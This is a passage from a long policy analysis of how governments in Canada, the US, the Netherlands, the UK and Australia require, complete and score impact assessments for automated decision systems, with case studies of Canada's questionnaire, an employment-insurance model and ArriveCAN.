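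Some of the 28 assessments also cover systems that are not among the 409. The directive applies to rule-based software that nobody would put in an AI register, and some published assessments are of older tools, such as the one that read proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app in 2021. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook in the register, and couldn't tell whether officials had left it out or listed it under another name. Immigration officers use this tool to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years.

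Das and colleagues think the scarcity of completed assessments suggests a gap between what the directive requires and what departments do. They also cite a Western University count in Ontario that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. They may be right about the gap, but neither figure can measure it unless we know how many of the tools needed an assessment. For example, it is hard to tell from outside whether one border agency system needs an assessment. The system helps to flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other in the register. Whether the requirement applies depends on when the agency acquired or last modified the system and on whether it counts as a national security system.

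The register is still a draft for consultation. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "(and some are)", and proposes that each register entry link to the system's assessment. If departments also had to give a reason for each system without an assessment, outsiders could work out a compliance rate and challenge doubtful exemptions. In 2024, Dutch government auditors came closer to a proper base for such a rate by asking organisations about the risk assessment of each of 433 AI systems.

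### How wide the duty should be

The best argument for a narrow duty is that good assessments need people who are in short supply. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of Canada's questionnaire, told Kaye that technical staff may not know enough about law and social effects to do an assessment. Teams that include legal and policy specialists do better. GAO found that one IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and that the agency's AI governance team stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because it no longer had the staff.

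Much of the AI that agencies use doesn't need to be assessed. OMB lists 20 everyday uses that agencies can report collectively, such as scheduling meetings, planning a route and unlocking a phone with a face scan. Before OMB made this list, some agencies had unintentionally padded their inventories. Brookings found entries for R and Stata, which are general-purpose statistical software.

Widening the duty could lower the catch rate. In the invented example, the duty covered 60% of faulty systems, assessments identified the fault in half of those assessed, and the catch rate was 10.5%. Suppose a government extends the duty to 90% of faulty systems without hiring anyone, and its overstretched teams now identify the fault in only a quarter of the faulty systems they assess. If the other two rates stay the same, the catch rate falls to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 8%.

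This is a good reason to exempt trivial tools but not simple ones, and a definition of AI exempts simple tools at least as much as trivial ones. If the housing department replaced its model with a rule, written by officials, to investigate every claimant who arrived in the country within the past five years, immigrants would fare at least as badly as they did under the biased model. M-25-21 would not require an assessment, because it doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. Canada's directive would require one, because it covers criteria that officials devise using their own judgement.

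Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, without using machine learning. Even the Canadian wording might not reliably cover a scheme like that, because the Government of Canada's guide excludes software that only automates calculations, and a department could describe averaging as a calculation. The better reading is that the average replaces an official's judgement about what someone earned in a given fortnight, but the department would choose between the two readings.

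A duty based on what software does to people, whatever the technique, therefore seems safer than one based on a definition of AI. Canada's experience gives little sign that such a duty has to be unmanageable. The whole federal government published at least 28 assessments in the six years to March 2026, or about five a year. The number could be small because few new systems help to decide anything about people, or because departments aren't doing all the assessments they owe.

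## Whether required assessments are done on time

The second term in the formula, P(done | covered), is the probability that an agency finishes a required assessment before the system affects anyone. The best recent evidence comes from the United States. Every federal agency had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, including an impact assessment and testing, or to stop using it. Many published AI inventories before and after that date, so outsiders could see what had changed.

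Agencies had faced a similar deadline before, when the Biden administration's memorandum told them to have a similar set of practices in place by December 1, 2024. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), a Stanford University study by Lawrence, Cui and Ho, had already found the government slow to carry out its own AI rules. The study covered two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020, which together contained 45 requirements. From public information, Lawrence, Cui and Ho could confirm that the government had met fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had published no AI inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The true rate of compliance may have been higher, because an agency can meet a requirement without announcing it, but that is a weaker explanation for the missing inventories, which agencies were supposed to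 publish.

### What the inventories lacked before the deadline

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies mostly published these inventories in early 2026, before the deadline, so where information was missing, the work could still have been under way. Officials could also have done the work without reporting it. The figure therefore doesn't show how many assessments weren't done.

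A use was also counted in the 85% even if only one answer was missing. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, has nine fields about safeguards in its inventory. If every agency had the same nine fields, and each field was filled in for 81% of uses with the gaps scattered at random, only 0.81^9, or about 15%, of uses would have complete entries, leaving 85% with at least one gap. The figure would also be 85% if that share of entries had no safeguard information at all.

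The VA's entries seem to have been closer to the second case. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department added sections on the minimum practices when it updated its inventory for the deadline. The VA has 90 of the government's deployed high-impact uses, which is at least a fifth of them, since the 445 uses that agencies labelled high-impact include some that are not yet deployed. If Brookings counted the earlier version, the VA's decision to leave out those sections accounts for a good part of the 85%.

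### What agencies did in April

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The VA said it had complied, and had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also moved four other uses from "deployed" back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to those four.

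Those four could be successes for the policy. If the VA looked for evidence that a tool was safe, found none and stopped using it, the deadline worked as intended. But the VA may have lacked only the paperwork for a sound tool, or changed a tool's official status while staff kept using it. Readers can't tell from an inventory which of these happened, because it records a tool's official status and not whether anyone is using it.

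The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of federal standards. Its earlier inventory did not include risk levels, so outsiders can't tell how many high-impact uses the department stopped, if any. The new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Two other agencies met part of the requirement by reclassifying systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the minimum practices. The Department of Energy did this in April with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, but still had one deployed high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements.

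These changes may well have been corrections. A general office assistant seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, so the original label was perhaps overcautious. However, the agencies made the changes just as the label began to have consequences. A compliance rate that counts only the uses still labelled high-impact rises whenever an agency removes the label from an unready system, whether or not the change is justified.

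NASA's and the State Department's accounts didn't quite match their inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory showed that NASA was still developing a way to monitor the system and had not completed the independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory now listed as retired a high-impact use that had been in a pilot earlier in the year. Its other two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but the inventory had no information about an appeal process for either.

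Other agencies published little that outsiders could check. The General Services Administration's inventory gave no risk levels. Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security) posted no update at the time and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings said this was no excuse because officials had known the deadline well in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), pointed out that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024.

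### Homeland Security's update in July

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more to do than most agencies. By early 2025, its inspector general had identified 20 areas where it needed to improve its governance of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The department has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, many of them in policing and immigration.

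DHS posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Under the memorandum, DHS should have stopped using any high-impact system that was not compliant on April 3. Anex-Ries said the update did not make clear what had happened between April and July to the uses that had lacked safeguard information.

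Some entries became less informative. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It published no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at CDT, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". He may be right that the agency did the work, but the old answers could prove only that someone had filled in the fields.

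DHS explained another downgrade, that of the Consular Consolidated Database. Immigration officers use the database to screen visa applications, and it includes facial recognition for detecting fraud. DHS said it was an advanced search function whose outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. Readers can at least dispute that claim, for example by asking what an officer does when the search suggests fraud.

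Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relisted a tool that captures and analyses licence plates as a pilot, without saying why, although it had been operating the tool since September 2025. It also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". A limited pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies are still supposed to apply them where practicable. The new status would be correct if ICE had cut the tool back to a small trial, but if it was using the tool as widely as before, the change only removed the duty to finish the safeguards.

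ICE also corrected its entry for a translation tool, which the January inventory had listed as not yet deployed. In July, ICE reported that the tool had been in use since June 2025 and described its vendor, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Bowman praised the new entry but noted that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a full year before the public inventory showed it.

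The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also part of DHS, raised the rating of a screening tool, Answer Engine, to high-impact. It reported on the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as "not applicable". Bowman objected that an error by the tool could stop someone from travelling or get them detained.

DHS also retired four uses. One was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. Another was a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which ICE had introduced only in January 2026. The other two were a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water and a tool for writing source code. TSA deleted a fifth entry without giving a reason. That entry was for AskTSA, a customer service assistant that had been in use since December 2024.

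The retirement of the Hurricane Score is the closest example of a mandatory assessment catching a failure. The score affected how the government supervises people, so it was the sort of system impact assessments are meant to examine, and ICE withdrew it during the first round of mandatory assessments under the new memorandum. But FedScoop found no published reason for the withdrawal. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE in the way it intended, which an agency could discover without an impact assessment. If an assessment did reveal a serious fault, the score had already been in use for seven years.

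### Why agencies hardly used waivers

Agencies could also have kept a non-compliant system running under a written waiver. In April, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy had one of the few in use. The department waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had classed the tool as not high-impact, so no independent review was required.

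The gaps at NASA, the State Department and the EPA make it hard to believe that agencies used few waivers because nearly every system was ready. More likely, officials with unready systems had easier options. A waiver is an admission that the agency isn't meeting a specific requirement. Calling the system a pilot, or deciding that it isn't high-impact, removes the requirement. Agencies are supposed to report when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but they can do so without giving the public a reason, as Customs and Border Protection did.

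Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and thinks they could then show how well agencies are managing the risks. A rise in waivers could be good news if it meant agencies were admitting to gaps they now conceal.

### What a filled-in field proves

The American inventories show whether an official has answered a question about an assessment. But to estimate the second term in the formula, a researcher would need to know whether the assessment exists, is complete and was finished before launch.

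An agency can fill in a field before it has completed the work. ICE's licence plate entry, for example, read "in-progress" in every safeguard field. Even a "yes" is self-reported, and outsiders usually have no published assessment to check it against.

The deadline applied to systems that were already running, many of which had been affecting people for years. An agency that assessed a 2021 system in March 2026 met the deadline, but under the formula it was five years late. The VA's 90 complete entries therefore can't be counted as 90 on-time assessments. A useful inventory would list each system's launch date and assessment date.

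### The September 2026 report on the IRS

Auditors can check the answers. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service, completed such a review, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

TIGTA interviewed programme managers and data scientists and looked at how the IRS had documented its data checks in its AI impact assessments. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the IRS had documents describing numerous testing procedures in one of five cases and no testing documentation in the other four.

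Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data in every case, and TIGTA accepted that the IRS had been completing such checks. The finding is therefore about missing records. But an undocumented check is of little use in an impact assessment. In the Canadian housing example, suppose a data scientist compared the model's errors for immigrants and for everyone else but kept no record of the method or the result. The official approving the system would have to rely on the data scientist's word, and a later team couldn't repeat the comparison after an update. IRS managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

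Some assessments were also unfinished. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks. Bracken reported that the IRS had agreed to complete the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline. Neither article gives the number of missing assessments, so the only rate available is the one-in-five figure, which measures documentation.

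In November 2024, TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recommended that the IRS speed up the creation of its AI governance structure, and IRS managers agreed. The agency then lost many of the people who would have done this work. Three-quarters of its AI governance staff left, Government Executive (2026) reported, and a separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half of its members by May 2025, before the IRS disbanded the office. A legal deadline can't do much about a staff shortage like this, and it can force the agency to switch systems off only if somebody enforces it.

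Other auditors have found similar gaps. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general concluded that the department did not fully meet the governance and cybersecurity requirements for its critical AI systems, according to MeriTalk.

### The Dutch audit of 2024

The best source for a rate based on individual systems across a whole government is a survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit. It asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, or had used or tried out in the previous five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems in total. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status.

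The most often quoted result is that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their systems. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), bases this figure on 287 of the 433 systems, leaving out those that had ended or whose status was unknown. Organisations said they had weighed the risks of 132 systems (46%) and had not for 81 (28%). They didn't know whether they had for the other 74 (26%).

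The "more than half" figure combines the last two groups. If all 74 uncertain cases did have an assessment, the completion rate would be 206 out of 287, or 72%. If none did, it would be 46%. The lower figure is probably closer to what matters, because an assessment that nobody in the organisation can find is unlikely to be influencing how staff use the system.

Neither figure is quite a compliance rate, because 167 of the 287 systems were experiments. When organisations had not weighed the risks, several said they would do so when they put the system into use, and others said the system used only public information or no personal data. Some of these reasons are sound, but a trial that already affects real people needs an assessment at the start. The auditors also found that the risks had not been weighed for about a third (roughly ten) of the 30 systems that the organisations themselves rated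 as high-risk.

The auditors accepted a wide range of documents as evidence that an organisation had weighed the risks. The most common was a DPIA. Some organisations had used the FRAIA, while others cited an information security scan, a quick checklist or a business case. One decided that the FRAIA did not suit its system and wrote its own framework. Many organisations complained that a full assessment took a long time and that they didn't know when it was good enough. The auditors did not check the quality of any of the 132 assessments or confirm that they existed.

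Organisations had entered only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) in the public algorithm register, so the public could see very few of them there. Because registration was not compulsory for all the systems, an organisation that left one out did not necessarily break a rule.

The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to rate their systems as low risk, because the AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and none for minimal-risk ones. The organisations rated their own systems, and put 155 of the 287 in the minimal-risk category, 60 in limited risk and 30 in high risk, with 42 unknown. Most of the systems did internal work such as searching documents, so the low ratings may be right, and the auditors did not show that anyone had acted on the incentive. The American relabelling in April 2026 is a little more suggestive because the ratings changed around the deadline, but it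 could also have innocent explanations.

In its English summary, the Netherlands Court of Audit added that for 35% of the systems in use, organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because they had set no goals in advance. An assessment has to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, which is hard if nobody has decided what the benefits should be.

Since the audit, the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which has eased the pressure on Dutch organisations. National policy still called for all high-impact algorithms to be in the register by the end of 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of risk assessments, so the two-year-old figure of 46% remains the latest.

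### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Outsiders can't calculate a completion rate for Canada because they don't know how many systems needed an assessment, only that at least 28 have a published one. Individual cases show that departments sometimes fail to complete required assessments. In 2021, the *Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI hiring services in a recruitment campaign without completing the required questionnaire. The amended directive's grace period for older systems ended on June 24, 2026, but the government does not appear to have published a count of how many met the deadline.

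In the UK, organisations don't have to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders usually learn that one is missing only when the regulator acts. In July 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had begun using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023 without first doing a DPIA. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often public bodies launch risky systems before assessing them.

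The UK also has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools and list any impact assessments they have done. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, that only 33 records had been published by that January. There was no official count of the tools that should have had a record. The number of records is also a poor measure of how many DPIAs were completed, because a department could complete a DPIA and not publish a record.

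Australia's federal requirement is too new to have produced a meaningful completion rate, but auditors have measured compliance with an earlier, internal requirement at the Australian Taxation Office, which has its own data ethics assessment for AI models. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found that the tax office had 43 models in production in May 2024, and that 74% of its models in production had no completed assessment. This is among the clearest evidence of late assessments in any of these countries, because the models were already running and the auditors checked the agency's records. However, it covers only one agency and an assessment the agency had imposed on itself, so a legal duty might have produced a better result.

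### The available rates

None of these figures measures the second term in the formula. That would require knowing how many systems had to be assessed and when agencies finished each assessment. The Dutch and Australian figures come closest. They count individual systems and suggest that agencies often trial a system or put it into use before assessing it.

| Place and date | Measure | Result | Denominator | Source |
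|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, orders and statute of 2019–2020 | Requirements that public information showed the government had met | Fewer than 40% | 45 requirements, not systems | Lawrence, Cui and Ho |
| US, 2025 inventories | Entries missing some required safeguard information | More than 85% | All deployed high-impact uses | Brookings |
| US Department of Veterans Affairs, April 2026 | Entries with all nine safeguard fields filled in | 90 of 90 | Deployed high-impact uses, after the department moved or retired four others | FedScoop |
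| US State Department, April 2026 | Entries with information about an appeal process | 0 of 2 | High-impact uses left after one retirement | FedScoop |
| US Internal Revenue Service, September 2026 | Cases with documents describing the testing | 1 of 5 | Cases in the TIGTA review | Bracken |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Systems whose risks the organisation said it had weighed | 132 of 287 (46%) | AI systems in use or on trial | Algemene Rekenkamer |
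| Netherlands, 2024 | Systems in the public register | 22 of 433 (5%) | All systems listed, including those that had ended | Algemene Rekenkamer |
| Canada, to March 2026 | Published assessments | At least 28, no rate | Unknown number of systems subject to the duty | Government portal and earlier counts |
| UK, January 2025 | Published transparency records | 33, no rate | Unknown number of tools subject to the standard | Public Accounts Committee |
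| Australian Taxation Office, May 2024 | Models without a completed data ethics assessment | 74% | AI models in production | Australian National Audit Office |

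## How Canada's questionnaire scores risk and what the published assessments contain

The third term in the formula, P(identified | done), is the probability that a completed assessment identifies the fault. Canada is the best place to look for evidence because departments there must publish their completed questionnaires, some of which show the points for every answer. The points also determine which safeguards a department must have.

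### How answers become an impact level

Canada's current questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six groups. The points from all six groups add up to the raw impact score. The 41 questions about safeguards produce a separate mitigation score.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, risk of exploitation by fraudsters |
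| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it, whether there is a manual fallback |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrets, how hard the outputs are to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision, such as social assistance or immigration |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and finances; how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, number of sources, security classification |
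| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, and when |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The mitigation score has no effect until it reaches 80% of its maximum. At that point, the form deducts 15% from the raw impact score. If R is the raw impact score and M is the mitigation score, the current score S is:

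S = R if M < 0.8 × 77

S = 0.85 × R if M ≥ 0.8 × 77

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a team needs 62 points to get the deduction. Dividing S by 169 gives the percentage that determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I:** little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None under the 2023 text |
| **II:** moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | No requirement for a human decision | None under the 2023 text; the deputy head since 2025, according to Button |
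| **III:** high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head |
| **IV:** very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

The requirements increase most between levels II and III. At levels III and IV, the directive requires people to intervene at specific points in the process and a person to make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out.

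Suppose the team behind the housing benefit score gets 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 2 for the decision, 32 for impact and 32 for data. (The figures are invented.) The raw impact score is 95, which is 56% of 169, so the system is at level III. The team also gets 6 points for its consultations and 55 for its other safeguards, for a mitigation score of 61. That is 79% of the maximum, so there is no deduction.

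Suppose the team changes one safeguard answer from no to yes and gains a point. The mitigation score rises to 62, the deduction applies, and the current score falls from 95 to 80.75. That is 48% of 169, so the housing score drops to level II. The software and the people it affects are the same, but the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

A single point is easy to earn. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which the department completed on an earlier version of the form, a team earned one by answering yes when asked whether it had built security and privacy into the system from the concept stage.

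The deduction can lower a system from level III to level II if its raw score is between 51% and just under 59%, and from level IV to level III if its raw score is no higher than about 88%. There is a reasonable case for rewarding good safeguards, since a department that keeps an audit trail and lets claimants appeal has probably made its system safer. But the reward is all or nothing, and it depends on the team's own answers. A student in Johnson and Heidari's classroom study complained that many of the Canadian safeguard questions were about whether a procedure existed, without specifying what it should consist of.

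The government also tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguard questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a housing team that didn't know how long a false accusation might affect a claimant would have to record that the effects were likely to be brief.

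A team could easily adjust its answers until it got the level it wanted. The students could see their score at the bottom of the web page, and one wanted a way to go back and see which other answers would lower it. That would help an honest team understand its result, but it would also help a team that was seeking a lower level. In version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, answers stayed on users' own computers, where the government had no access to them. The published pages contain no example of a department adjusting its answers to lower its level, and at level II and above a peer reviewer is supposed to check the final answers. But a team that lowered its result from level II to level I would also avoid the peer review.

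### Questions about testing, but no error rates

The government rewrote the questions in 2025, and several in the new version could expose a fault (*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). Before launch, the team must state whether it has assessed how the system performs for clients who differ in characteristics such as gender, age, race and language. If it has, it must also state whether it found any differences and whether they were justified. Other questions cover bias in the training data, variables that could act as proxies for protected characteristics (as a postcode can for ethnicity), and the effect on people the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

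The new form also covers accessibility and the groups that a system could harm disproportionately, which a student in the classroom study had found missing from the 2023 version.

However, none of the risk questions requires an error rate. A team that has tested its system describes in its own words its approach and any differences it found. It doesn't have to state what share of honest claimants the model flagged, how many cases it tested or whether those cases were real. Judging by the government's description, the safeguard questions mostly concern processes. The directive separately requires departments to test their systems, so they may well have these figures, but the public will see them on the form only if the team chooses to include them.

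For the housing score, the question about bias in the training data is probably the most likely to catch the problem. The team can answer yes, no or unsure, and must explain its answer. But an official who didn't know that investigators had focused on immigrants in the past might check the model against the old files, find that it matched them well for every group, and answer no in good faith. The check would miss the bias because the files don't record errors that investigators never looked for.

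Another question, about who collected the training data, could even be misleading. In the employment department's assessment, the answer "Your institution" scored one point. But in the housing example, the bias comes from the department's own investigations.

Students in the classroom study used Canada's form, one from the US Chief Information Officers Council or one from Microsoft. Half of the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed a version that would interview job applicants. Students tended to pick up the concerns that their form mentioned. Only the Council's form had a question about children under 18, and several students who used it listed effects on children among their main concerns. Students who used Canada's form wrote about audit trails and about who would lose their jobs to automation.

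Students also rated, on a scale of one to five, how much responsibility machine learning experts had for dealing with the problems. The average across all three forms rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The rise was largest for the Canadian form, at 0.42, and Johnson and Heidari suggest this may be because it had the most detailed section on safeguards. These are small differences among 38 people, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

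Students who used the Canadian form to assess the general-purpose chatbot were especially likely to say that parts of the form didn't fit, probably because it required them to specify the system's intended use. Many students, whichever form they used, also lacked the information to answer some questions, and one team said it had made many assumptions about how the developers would build the system. Departments may have the same trouble when they first fill in the Canadian form, at the start of the design phase.

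### A benefits model at level I

The employment department's assessment is an example of a low score. Employment insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and new information about a claim can require officers to recalculate the amount. Such information created about 300,000 items of work a year from 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the claims with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the others.

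The team's answers scored 30 out of a possible 126 points on the Government of Canada's previous version of the tool, or 23.8%, which is level I. The safeguards listed for that level did not include peer review, notice to claimants or special approval, and the software could make decisions without direct human involvement.

Eighteen of the 30 points came from the questions about data. Connecting the model to other IT systems added four points, as many as the model's effects on claimants' rights, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests added together. The team had rated each of those four effects "little to no impact", which was worth one point.

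Three more points would have brought the score to 26.2% and moved the model to level II. If each step up the scale adds one point, the team could have added them by rating the effects on economic interests and health as moderate and rating the duration of the effects one step higher. The department would then have had to get a peer review.

The assessment itself contained a reason to consider a higher rating. To explain why the effect on economic interests would be small, the team wrote that the model identified claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". It added that the worst case would be closing a claim when the person was owed a higher benefit.

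The 90% figure has at least two possible meanings. It could mean that 90% of the claims the model marked as unchanged really were unchanged. In that case, for every 100,000 claims it marked, 10,000 people would have been on the wrong rate, some overpaid and others underpaid. Or it could mean that the model found 90% of the unchanged claims, which would not measure how many underpaid claimants it missed. The form didn't require the team to say which it meant or to break the errors down by type.

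The assessment identified a possible fault and still gave it the lowest score. This doesn't show that anyone lost money. The department planned random manual checks of claims the model had marked as unchanged, and officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. But claimants who don't know they are underpaid have little reason to ask, so detecting underpayments depends largely on how many claims officers check, and the assessment doesn't give that number.

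Other answers suggest that nobody read the form closely before the department published it. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog appears in six answers, including the explanations of why the model would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality and dignity. The team also said both that the model would connect to other IT systems and that the information stayed in a closed system with no such connections. The second answer earned one safeguard point, which didn't affect the level because the mitigation score was 29 out of 46, well short of the 80% needed for the deduction. A careful reader would have noticed the contradiction, but the directive doesn't require an outside reader at level I.

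### What the ArriveCAN assessment covered

ArriveCAN is a better test because it later failed in public. Travellers to Canada used the app during the pandemic to submit their travel and health information, including proof of vaccination. In the summer of 2022, it mistakenly sent about 10,200 people instructions to quarantine. An impact assessment of part of the app had been on the Open Government Portal since October 27, 2021.

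The Public Health Agency of Canada published that assessment, and its title limits it to the recognition of proof of vaccination. According to the summary of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021), the system scanned travellers' vaccination documents using optical character recognition, which converts images of text into machine-readable text.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces the fault to version 3.0 of the app, released on June 28, 2022. The app kept a "quarantine_exempted" field for each traveller, set to false by default. It normally worked out the right value from the traveller's other information, such as a valid proof of vaccination. But if someone using an Apple device saved the form after selecting who was travelling and finished it later, the app skipped that calculation and left the value as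 false.

Officers at the border viewed travellers' information in a different program, which made its own assessment and correctly showed the travellers as vaccinated and exempt. The officers therefore let them through without telling them to quarantine. They couldn't see the wrong value in ArriveCAN, and the app would update it only if they changed something in their own program, which they had no reason to do. ArriveCAN then sent the travellers messages that told them to quarantine and report on their health, and warned of fines of up to $5,000. People who didn't respond could get a call from the Public Health Agency, whose staff had received the same wrong value.

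These travellers would have received the messages even with perfect scanning, so the episode is not a case of the assessment missing a fault in the software it covered.

In the assessment, however, the agency wrongly assumed that a border officer's decision would override the app's. It rated the scanning at level II partly because an officer would inspect by hand any proof of vaccination that ArriveCAN couldn't recognise, and then decide what the traveller had to do. The agency reasoned that this would make the effect of the app's output "both reversible and brief in duration". In 2022, the app sent out wrong decisions even though officers had made the right ones.

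A questionnaire was unlikely to reveal a bug in a save function that didn't exist yet. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), which ran the app, missed the bug even after putting version 3.0 through more than 1,800 test cases and about 2,700 more to check that existing features still worked. But an assessment could have revealed the weakness in the design, which was that the quarantine messages didn't depend on the officer's decision. The team might have noticed this if it had followed a single traveller's record from the app to the officer and on to the messages. The Privacy Commissioner's office thought CBSA should have designed the system so that an adverse decision took effect only after an officer had actively made it.

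A higher impact level might not have helped. At level III, the directive would have required a person to make the final decision, and anyone reading the description of ArriveCAN would have concluded that a person did. The 2025 wording is a little more promising because it includes the question about people whom a system wrongly includes, so a team would have to consider a vaccinated traveller needlessly quarantined for 14 days. But if the team still believed that an officer would correct every mistake, it could again give the effect a low rating.

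CBSA knew wrong notifications were possible. By April 27, 2022, two months before the faulty release, its contact page had a form for vaccinated travellers who had received messages telling them to quarantine. Even so, CBSA didn't identify the fault until July 14 or fix it until July 20, and the affected travellers didn't get a correction by email until July 26.

The Commissioner's office accepted that routine monitoring of submissions would probably not have revealed the fault, because it affected only 0.5% of them. Comparing the two programs would have been a more direct check, because their results for the same travellers were opposite. Even a random sample of 600 submissions would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one affected submission (1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95). The office concluded that CBSA had broken the Privacy Act by failing to take all reasonable steps to ensure the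 information was accurate, but CBSA disagreed.

The part of ArriveCAN that the Public Health Agency did assess seems to have had problems too. An undated CBSA notice warned that the app had trouble with vaccination certificates from the European Union. Until CBSA fixed the problem, foreign travellers who passed a manual check of the requirements were not to be denied boarding. The assessment had already described a similar failure, but this doesn't count as a catch because travellers still encountered the fault.

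How reliably the app scanned a certificate also depended on where it came from. John Ossowski, a former president of CBSA, told a parliamentary committee that the app used very basic character recognition for some countries, according to openparliament.ca. For Canadian certificates, it could read a QR code, and CBSA was very confident in the result. Travellers and officials would have learned much more from a table of error rates by country than from a single impact level.

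### Canada's visa triage system

The immigration department (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some routine applicants automatically. An officer still checks whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and only officers can refuse an application. IRCC published an impact assessment of the software in January 2022, along with a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency.

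In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote online. They analysed the assessment and the peer review using a framework that covers bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the groups specifically about visitor visas.

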